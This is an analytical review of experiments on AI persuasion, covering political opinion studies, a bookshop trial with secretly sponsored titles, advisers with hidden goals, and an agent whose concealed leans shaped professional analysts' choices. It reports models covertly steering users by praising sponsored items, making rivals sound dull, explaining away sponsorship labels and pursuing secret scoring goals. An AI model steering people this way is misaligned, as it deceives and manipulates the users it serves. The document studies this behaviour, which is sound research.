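In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, language models changed people's political opinions mainly by supplying a lot of facts. Personal information added very little, and most of the change faded within months. These results give little support to Chaudhary and Penn, who expect that the more an assistant knows about its users, the better it will steer them. Some researchers conclude that fears of manipulation by AI are overstated.

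### The case for staying calm

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that chatbots can persuade. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition, a model may change many people's minds without manipulating anyone.

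Simon also calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Experiments get people's attention by paying them to talk to a chatbot, but a political campaign would have to get voters to open a chat about planning law and stay in it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful, but campaigns could already buy persuasion at a similar price.

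If AI were a superhuman persuader, its effects should also be visible outside the laboratory. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for them and finds no evidence, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Private chats leave few traces for outsiders to study, however, so this absence is weaker evidence than it seems. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, lists reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment and of state-linked actors using it to build false identities. These reports show that people are trying to influence others with AI, but not how well it works.

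### What changed people's minds

The main evidence for the sceptical view comes from AISI and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes, so keeping people's attention may be easier than getting it in the first place.

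Talking to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, moved opinions by an average of 8.6 or 11.8 points, depending on the version. An average of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive. The last column below comes from the version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that *Science* accepted.

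| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies (open models only) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (a projection for leading models) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
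| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, and the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Two well-known campaigning techniques, moral reframing (presenting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic questions and listening), did worse than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Each additional fact-checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers did not randomise the number of claims directly, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may explain part of this.

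Personal information added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Hackenburg and colleagues supplied it in three ways: they gave models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included those reasons along with facts such as age and party, and used all of this information to choose among possible replies. None of the three added more than a point, though some other studies found larger effects from personal data. Models without the information could still learn about people during the conversation by reading and answering their objections, so the 0.43 points measure the benefit of having personal information beforehand, in addition to what people reveal as they talk.

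A later study suggests that AI's advantage over people also comes largely from the amount of information it supplies. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI content could be as effective as human writing in experiments. By June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had found that it could be more effective. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

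The researchers then had some models write at human speed and length, averaging about 55 words per reply instead of 294 and waiting a minute and a half before each one. These models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. A sceptic can reasonably say that AI persuades in much the same way as a good debater but works faster.

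### Facts in elections and against conspiracy theories

Persuasion that works through facts could leave people better informed. Simon describes a 2025 study in *Nature* in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked, during election campaigns, with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and according to Tadepalli, the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Here too, the AI persuaded people mostly with relevant facts and evidence. A voter who spends ten minutes hearing evidence about a candidate's policies may be in a better position to choose than one who has watched a thirty-second advertisement that appeals mainly to emotion.

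Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether argument works, since many people assume that believers ignore evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduced conspiracy beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the study included a follow-up after two months, but they also cite newer work by Costello and others in which models persuaded people of conspiracy theories. An AI that is good at presenting evidence can apparently also make a poor case look well supported.

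In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford still considers it good news that facts persuade best. One worry is that political rivals will compete to find, twist or invent facts until nobody values them any more. Stafford answers that people already do this without AI and that facts have kept some of their value. This is a fair reply to the fear that public debate will collapse, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to take a medicine based on one invented statistic.

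### More persuasive, less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

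The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The shift in opinion would rise from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. The AI would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (nearly 30%) would be false or doubtful, compared with about one in the average condition.

This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed one large open model to make up facts, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works.

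The loss of accuracy matters more because people struggled to spot inaccurate claims. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Accuracy varied widely among the models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. People may therefore learn a good deal from an accurate model, but they will have trouble telling it from an inaccurate one.

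### From opinions to signatures and money

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could go beyond changing survey answers and get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and pig welfare. To sign, people had to give their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

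Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with chats about an unrelated topic. In the first experiment, people also gave an average of 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation.

Different models did best at changing opinions and at winning signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate one. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways of changing opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge added 20.6. A model that could mix all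 the strategies, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people would feel if they did nothing, added 23.7.

These results count against the idea that AI persuasion is mostly argument. A sceptic could reply that, because the effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, it was closer to a reminder than to a conversion. But the father who makes his daughter feel guilty about the holidays may also be pushing her to do something she half wants to do. An appeal to regret can be a guilt trip too, if the regret is out of proportion to what is at stake.

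The largest difference between AI and people was in raising donations. In the last experiment in the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues brought in 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After talking with a canvasser or an AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

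This time the AI relied on a different kind of fact, telling people what a donation like theirs would achieve. Facts can evidently move people to act when they are about the act itself. The researchers gave the AI no other strategy, so nobody knows whether appeals to regret or flattery would have raised more money.

### Can anyone weigh 37 claims?

Rational persuasion depends on evidence that the person can examine, and examining it is difficult when an AI makes 37 claims in one conversation. The typical conversation with a persuader in the opinion experiments lasted 14 minutes, so a person checking every claim would have had less than half a minute for each and no time to reply.

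However, most people can't check most of what they know. A patient who accepts a surgeon's figure for the risk of an operation is reasoning well, because surgeons usually get such figures right and patients expect them to mention the bad ones. Likewise, presenting someone with many facts can be rational persuasion if the source is reliable and the selection is fair. In these experiments, researchers told the models to argue for one side, and some models were wrong more than a third of the time. Trusting them as a patient trusts a surgeon would have been a mistake, even for a person whose own reasoning was sound.

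It also matters why more claims persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may strengthen the case a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people are responding to reasons. But they may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. A model that benefits from this is exploiting a mental shortcut, which counts as manipulation in El-Sayed and colleagues' framework. An experimenter could test whether adding true but irrelevant facts to a good case makes it persuade more people.

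The listener's attitude also matters. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to change a machine's mind. Since a model wrote the replies in both groups, better arguments cannot explain the difference, and some of AI's influence seems to come from people not bothering to object.

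In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, and informed participants afterwards. Many participants probably guessed, but the influence on those who did not fails the hidden-influence test, even if every fact was true. Klenk would object instead that the models used facts because earlier experiments had shown that facts change minds, like the politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win elections.

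### From paid conversations to everyday advice

Simon's point about attention is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will swing elections, but much less reassuring about assistants. Someone who asks an assistant which phone to buy has already given it their attention and intends to act on the answer.

Fading effects are also less reassuring when a cinema needs a tired user to say yes only once than when a political campaign needs its effect to last until polling day. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after they had discussed a political issue, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could detect no effect on a new decision about donating, but Save the Children kept the original donations.

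In other ways, the experiments probably exaggerate what an ordinary assistant does. They used models instructed to persuade, and most assistants have no such instructions on most questions. Outside an experiment, few people would read 37 facts about a film. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than changing a pension or refusing an operation, and none of these experiments shows that AI could persuade people to do either.

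Political opinions may be unusually hard to move because people have often heard the arguments on both sides, whereas few people have a settled view on which of two dishwashers is better. In the debater study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This only hints at how persuasive AI would be about product choices, since even the less informed participants were discussing national policy.

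The participants also had no prior relationship with the AI they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, and that nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The findings may therefore not apply to an assistant that someone has consulted every day for a year. AISI has begun to look at longer relationships in a four-week study.

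The finding on personal information applies least well to the cinema ticket example. In the experiments, the models used people's opinions, ages and politics to choose what to say, whereas the system in Version C used the user's tiredness to choose when to speak. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a profile of someone's age and politics lets an AI find an irresistible argument, but they did not test an AI that waits to speak until someone is tired.

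## Do users notice when an assistant steers their choice?

The hidden-influence test depends on what people can see, so applying it to assistants requires knowing what users notice. In the political experiments, people could barely tell whether an AI had made things up, but catching an invented statistic takes some knowledge of the subject. A shopper doesn't need that knowledge to notice that an assistant keeps pushing one book. Even so, most people in the two main experiments on whether users notice steering did not report any.

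### A bookshop with secret sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes an early 2026 experiment by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The system randomly selected a fifth of the titles it showed and treated them as sponsored, but the researchers did not tell most participants about this.

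Because sponsorship was assigned at random, whichever book a reader would have liked best had a one-in-five chance of being sponsored. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of readers would therefore end up with a sponsored book.

Each reader used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search: an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- Neutral chat: an assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own description of each.
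- Persuasion: the same chat, but the model wrote the descriptions, and its system prompt told it to push the sponsored book hard and never mention the sponsorship.
- Labelled persuasion: the same hard push, with a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- Concealed persuasion: an instruction to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, and to keep the descriptions similar in length.

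The chats ran on five leading models of the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

With ordinary search, 22.4% of readers chose a sponsored book, close enough to 20% that chance could explain the difference. The share was 26.8% with neutral chat, 61.2% with persuasion, 55.5% with labelled persuasion and 40.7% with concealed persuasion. The table shows these results per 1,000 shoppers.

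| Version | Choose a sponsored book | Above the 200 expected by chance | Report noticing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 224 | 24 | 117 |
| Neutral chat | 268 | 68 | 107 |
| Persuasion | 612 | 412 | 223 |
| Labelled persuasion | 555 | 355 | 399 |
| Concealed persuasion | 407 | 207 | 146 |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference, and the gap of 44 shoppers between them could be due to chance. The big increase, another 344 shoppers, came when the model started writing the descriptions to make a sale. The books, the layout and the position of the sponsored title stayed the same.

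All five models could steer readers toward sponsored books. In the persuasion version of the experiment, 47.6% of readers using GPT-5.2 chose a sponsored book, compared with 62.5% to 67.9% for the other four models. Only about 80 readers used each model in that version, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

### How many people noticed

After choosing, readers answered a survey question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. In the persuasion version, 22.3% said yes, compared with 14.6% in the concealed version.

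Salvi and colleagues also calculated a detection score, which is easy to confuse with those percentages. Readers who had noticed bias were shown a list of every book they had seen and marked the ones they thought the assistant had favoured. Their score was the share of marked books that were sponsored, so one correct book out of two marked scored 50%. Everyone who had reported no bias scored zero. The average was 17.9% for persuasion and 9.5% for concealed persuasion. In the concealed version, about one in seven readers reported bias, and on average 68% of the books they marked were sponsored. The zeros for everyone else brought the average down to 9.5%.

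Some of those reports were probably guesses. About 11% of readers reported bias even with ordinary search, and they did little better than chance at marking the right books. If 11% is the background level of suspicion, persuasion added about 11 points, while concealed persuasion added only three or four, too few to distinguish from chance. But readers in the concealed version marked the right books far more often than guessing would explain, so some of them had evidently noticed the bias.

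Among 1,000 shoppers, persuasion changed the choices of at least 412, and 223 reported bias. Even if all 223 were among those whose choices changed, at least 189 others changed their choice without reporting bias. The same subtraction gives at least 61 for concealed persuasion. The real numbers are probably higher, because some of the people who reported bias will have chosen an ordinary book.

People who reported no bias may still have noticed the promotion. In the labelled version, about 60% said they had seen no bias, although the researchers had warned them about the promotion and labelled the books. It seems unlikely that so many people missed both. Some may have thought that a labelled advertisement isn't bias, or that booksellers normally praise books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels but did not connect them with the assistant's advice. The question therefore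 failed to identify some people who had seen the promotion, and this may have happened in the unlabelled versions too. The survey also came after the choice, so it cannot show whether the people who noticed did so in time to resist.

### Praise for one book, faint praise for the others

The researchers then looked at how the models had sold the books. They drew up a list of eleven techniques, six for making a book look better and five for making it look worse. Three other language models checked every description against the list, and a technique counted only if all three found it.

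The models praised almost every sponsored book in glowing terms, 96 percentage points more often than other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. The researchers' guide for identifying techniques gives the example "Since you loved *The Goldfinch*, you'll feel right at home". Provably false praise was rare, and its rate differed by only three points between sponsored and other books.

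Caveats, such as that the pacing was slow or that the book was not for everyone, were 55 percentage points more common for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones. The models also gave many unsponsored books a dull description, such as "A collection of cosmic horror short stories". On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

The model was most successful at selling the sponsored book when it gave competing books caveats and dull descriptions, and next most successful when it appealed to the reader's tastes. Glowing praise had no clear link with success, but it was so common that there were few cases without it for comparison. The researchers did not randomise the techniques. The model may have disparaged the alternatives more when a reader was already interested in the sponsored book, so the figures do not prove that this technique worked.

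This differs from the political conversations, which persuaded mostly through facts. The language about sponsored books was slightly less analytical than that about the rest. This kind of persuasion may also explain why few people complained. Most shoppers know to be wary of a gushing recommendation, but a dull sentence about a book doesn't look like an attempt to influence anyone. To notice the steering, a reader would have to compare all five descriptions and wonder why four were so flat.

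In the concealed version, the models mostly used less persuasion. The gap in personal appeals fell from 65 points to 33, the gap in caveats from 55 to 38, and the gap in dull descriptions from 42 to 8, no doubt partly because the prompt had asked for similar lengths. Concealment halved the number of extra shoppers, from 412 in 1,000 to 207. The weaker techniques, together with changes in writing style, statistically account for over 90% of that 20.5-point drop.

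### What the labels did

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that labels and a warning would make persuasion less effective. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The labels may therefore have done nothing or prevented a meaningful minority of these choices. The experiment does show that they did not cancel the effect, since 55.5% is still far above 20%.

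Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not randomly assign participants to see labels. They ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February with new participants. They recruited both groups in the same way, so the groups were probably alike. The comparison between labelled and concealed persuasion is stronger, because they ran those two versions together. The labelled hard sell beat the concealed version by almost 15 points. On these figures, a company that cared only about sales would do better to persuade users openly than covertly.

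The models sometimes presented the sponsorship label as a sign of quality, as in the researchers' example, "This book is sponsored because of its outstanding reception". Unlike a printed advertisement, an assistant can explain away its own label.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a *Science Advances* study in which slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on social issues. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the study involved more than 2,500 people and covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Here too, warning people about the slant beforehand did not stop the shift, nor did telling them about it afterwards.

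### A book or a dollar

Readers who were persuaded to choose a book may still have got a good one, so Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their choice by offering to replace the book with a dollar in cash. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences could be due to chance. Readers were also about equally confident in every version that the book would suit them, averaging about 3.8 out of 5.

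The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about five points in all three persuasion versions and by 3.2 in neutral chat. With search it fell by 1.2, which could be chance. The fall was just as large in the labelled version, where readers had known about the promotion from the start. They evidently learned something from hearing the whole design described as a study of persuasion that they had not learned from the labels.

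Most readers who had kept their book chose it again after the explanation. In the unlabelled persuasion version, about 152 of the 404 readers had turned down the dollar. After the explanation, 126 of them (83%) still turned it down and 26 took it. Five other readers gave up the dollar for the book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had produced "genuine conviction".

That reading is generous, because about 39% of readers in this version had chosen an ordinary book, and the explanation gave them little reason to change their minds. If people kept sponsored and ordinary books at the same rate, about 93 of the 152 had a sponsored one. If all 26 who switched came from that group, 28% of the group changed their minds, compared with 17% of all 152.

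Offering a dollar in place of the book is also the wrong way to judge what people lost by being persuaded. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet in every version most readers preferred a dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred two dollars. Keeping a book shows that someone thinks it is worth more than a dollar, but not that they think it is as good as the one the assistant talked them out of. An offer to swap it for any other book on the list would have tested that. People also tend to stand by what they have already chosen.

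The result does show that persuasion did not leave people with books they plainly didn't want. Susser and colleagues would not accept this as a defence, since they hold that people can be manipulated into a choice they are happy with. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it leaves people worse off would find little to object to in the result, but the experiment was not a sensitive test of whether persuasion left people worse off.

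### Advisers with a hidden goal

No choice in the bookshop was wrong, because readers' tastes differ. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave people choices in which one option was clearly best. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a revised version in September 2026.

The 233 participants, recruited in Chinese and English, were each given three imaginary situations. About half made decisions about money, such as buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or clothes online. One option met the customer's needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, one that exceeded the budget because of needless features, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it cost more in the end. The other half considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel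 with a close friend. The best option was to address the problem constructively, and the alternatives were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

People rated the four options from 1 to 10, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and knew the participant's personality traits. The neutral adviser had instructions to help. The researchers gave a second kind a secret goal, worth 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for another and nothing for the best. A third kind had the same goal and a list of known manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

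In the table, each cell gives the figure for money decisions first and for emotional ones second.

| Adviser | Decisions that moved to a bad option | People who called the adviser helpful | People who mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% / 12.8% | 97.5% / 87.2% | 0% / 2.6% |
| Secret goal | 61.4% / 42.3% | 86.8% / 86.5% | 13.2% / 8.1% |
| Secret goal and tactics | 59.6% / 41.5% | 78.9% / 75.6% | 28.9% / 9.8% |

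The figures for bad options include some people who started with a different bad option, not the right answer. But the average ratings show the same pattern. In the money decisions, the best option's average rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2 after a talk with the neutral adviser and fell from 6.5 to 5.2 after a talk with the adviser that had tactics.

The journal version measures the effect differently. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by about five to eight. This doesn't mean people were five to eight times as likely to prefer it, because odds grow faster than percentages. For example, a rise from 50% to 83% multiplies the odds by about five. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points for money decisions and up to 20 for emotional ones.

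Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not clearly make it more effective. With only a goal and a scoring rule, GPT-4o found its own ways of persuading people. In the money decisions, 11 of the 38 people whose adviser had the tactics mentioned a possible hidden motive, compared with 5 of the 38 whose adviser did not. These groups are too small to establish a difference, but the result is consistent with textbook tactics being easier to spot than simple one-sided advice.

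People can find an adviser helpful and still suspect its motives. Of those 38 people, 30 called the adviser helpful and 11 mentioned signs of a motive, so at least three did both. They may have valued the information and distrusted the recommendation. A company would therefore learn very little from satisfaction ratings about whether its assistant is steering people.

Sabour and colleagues counted the people who mentioned hidden motives, without being asked about them, when describing their overall impressions. This leaves out anyone who had a suspicion and did not mention it. The bookshop survey asked about bias, which can put the idea into people's heads and inflate the count. In both studies, only a minority of people objected to unlabelled steering.

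### Seeing the push but not the purpose

For Susser and colleagues, influence is hidden if people are unaware of the act, its aim or its mechanism. Readers in the persuasion version of the bookshop could see that the assistant was recommending a book, but they could not see its aim. A reader who noticed a bias might have guessed that the model tended to recommend thrillers, without knowing that a sponsor was behind the recommendation. So the survey's 22.3% does not measure how many people escaped hidden influence. By this test, the unlabelled versions are manipulative even for many of the readers who reported bias. The same is true of the advisers with a secret score.

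The labelled version is a harder case for the test because it disclosed its aim and still moved 355 shoppers in 1,000, compared with 412 without labels. If hiding the aim is what makes influence manipulative, the labels turned most of the manipulation into ordinary salesmanship but left most of its effect. A supporter of the test could accept this and say that the shoppers knew about the promotion and were free to ignore it.

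A better reply is that shoppers were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, but not that it would make the others sound dull. A careful shopper might discount the praise for a labelled book and still believe the lukewarm remarks about the other four. Because this part of the influence was hidden, Susser and colleagues can still call the labelled version manipulative, provided that shoppers are entitled to assume that an assistant describes unsponsored books fairly. Noggle's Mistake Account reaches the same conclusion more directly, because a shopper who wrongly thinks that four good books are dull has made a mistake, with or without a label.

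The experiments also show that the test is a poor measure of the size of the problem. Concealed persuasion was the most deliberately hidden of the three versions, but it influenced the fewest people. A regulator who targeted only concealment would leave the strongest selling methods unregulated.

### From a free book to a real purchase

Participants in both experiments had little at stake. The book was free, and the choices in the Sabour experiment were imaginary. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which people spending their own money would be free to do. On the other hand, they chose which books to sponsor at random. A real advertiser would pay to reach people who already like its kind of product, and who might be easier to persuade.

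Each experiment also lasted only one session, and the bookshop study took a typical reader about 11 minutes. Someone who used the same shop every week might notice that the assistant's recommendations had something in common, or might come to trust the assistant and stop checking what it recommended.

The biggest limit is that the researchers told the models to persuade. In both versions that kept the sponsorship secret, the system prompt even included a line saying that participants had agreed to be deceived. A model might be less likely to hide a sponsorship without that line. But models given the labelled prompt, which had no such line, pushed just as hard. If OpenAI keeps advertising out of ChatGPT's answers, as it says it does, its advertisements are more like the neutral chat, where a good position changed few people's choices, than the persuasion versions.

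Assistants can also lean towards an option without being told to. Slama, Souly and colleagues found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that five leading models gave donation advice in line with their own stated preferences. People can lose track of an assistant's influence even when it doesn't push hard, as Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin observed in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* among professional analysts whose AI agent argued honestly.

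Even an alert user would miss some steering. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) ran 325,000 tests on 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for users whose personal details they could read. Eight of the agents consistently picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for poorer users who made the same request. Some did so even when told to find the cheapest option. An agent can steer this way without flattering the user or criticising the alternatives. A wealthy user would see one reasonable-looking flight, and could discover the pattern only by comparing it with the flight the agent found for a poorer user.

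## Honest advice that settles the decision: a trial with professional analysts

A shopper choosing a free book has little reason to question an assistant's advice, but a professional analyst has more because they have to defend every choice to a client. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when an expert hands work to an AI agent (an assistant that carries out tasks), the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

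Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published the results in October 2026. They gave their agent nothing to sell and instructed it to argue honestly.

### A farm programme and five coin flips

The analysts worked for an invented client, the Greenfields farming cooperative. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the fullest account of the task. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an optional advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll it out or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% to be worth keeping. Analysts could also recommend a one-year trial.

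Farms had chosen whether to join, so those that joined may have been better run to begin with. Correcting for this requires causal inference, a set of methods for working out cause and effect without an experiment. All 50 analysts had passed a test of these methods, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. They did the analysis with Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code on request, which was running the model Claude Opus 4.8.

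The analysts had to make four choices on which competent analysts could disagree, and then the recommendation. For each analyst, the researchers tossed a virtual coin for each of these five decisions and put the results in the agent's system prompt, which the analyst could not see. They told the agent to treat the selected option as its own view, raise it when the work reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. They also told it not to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way.

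### How the measure changes the advice

One of the four choices was how to measure productivity, which the board had not defined. In an invented example, a farm would harvest 5 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000 without the service. With it, the farm harvests 5.3 tonnes at a cost of $1,040, because the advisers recommend more fertiliser. The harvest per hectare rises by 6%, well above the board's threshold, but the harvest per dollar rises by only about 2%, which is below it.

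Both calculations are correct. The first suits a cooperative that is short of land, and the second suits one that is short of money. Data about the farms would not show which calculation the board had in mind. In the trial, each of the four choices could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the threshold.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent's lean |
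|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Harvest per hectare, or harvest per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count for more | 90% |
| Comparison | Compare how much farms changed after joining with how much the others changed, or compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined, or the whole membership | 81% |

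### What the analysts decided

The analysts' choices matched the coin 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent's lean had made no difference. Assuming that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, reversing the coin would have reversed about 72 of every 100 choices (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The other 28 would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the coin by chance, which brings the total matches to 86.

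In 38 cases, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. When the agent disagreed, 60% of analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. A coin flip decided whether the agent disagreed, so the 60% comes from only about twenty cases. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent built the analysis and then argued for a different option on two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

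Someone who was convinced could have given that reply, but so could someone who wanted to move on, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which was more common. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the effect was not reliably smaller among analysts with more research experience, more education, higher self-rated skill or less trust in AI.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in about three-quarters of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and analysts often didn't ask. In 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

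The agent's lean on the final recommendation mattered less. When it favoured rolling out the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the trial does not establish that this lean had any effect. But the analysts had little left to decide by then, because they had already made the estimate that would be compared with the board's threshold.

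The earlier coin flips had more influence on the outcome. Among analysts who recommended either rollout or discontinuation, the leans alone predicted the recommendation correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it covers fewer than 50 people, so the 82% is a rough figure. Still, it is consistent with the design of the task. Giving way on any one choice was harmless because both options were sound, but together those concessions largely determined what analysts recommended to the board.

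### How the analysts explained their choices

The researchers then asked the analysts to explain in writing why they had chosen each option over the other. The analysts could not look back at the conversation, but they remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of all the analysts, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

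They were also confident in it. On a scale where 0 meant no better than a coin toss and 100 meant they would stake their professional reputation on it, analysts who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who went against the agent at least once averaged 73.

The German title of KIberblick's article means "Experts follow the agent without noticing", which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The researchers asked why an option was better, not where the idea came from. Someone who has heard that a bridge is closed will give the closure as the reason for a detour, without naming the person who mentioned it. Some of the agent's points were probably standard ones that an analyst might have made anyway. And 48% did not rate the recommendation as more their own, which means many of them knew that the agent had contributed a good deal.

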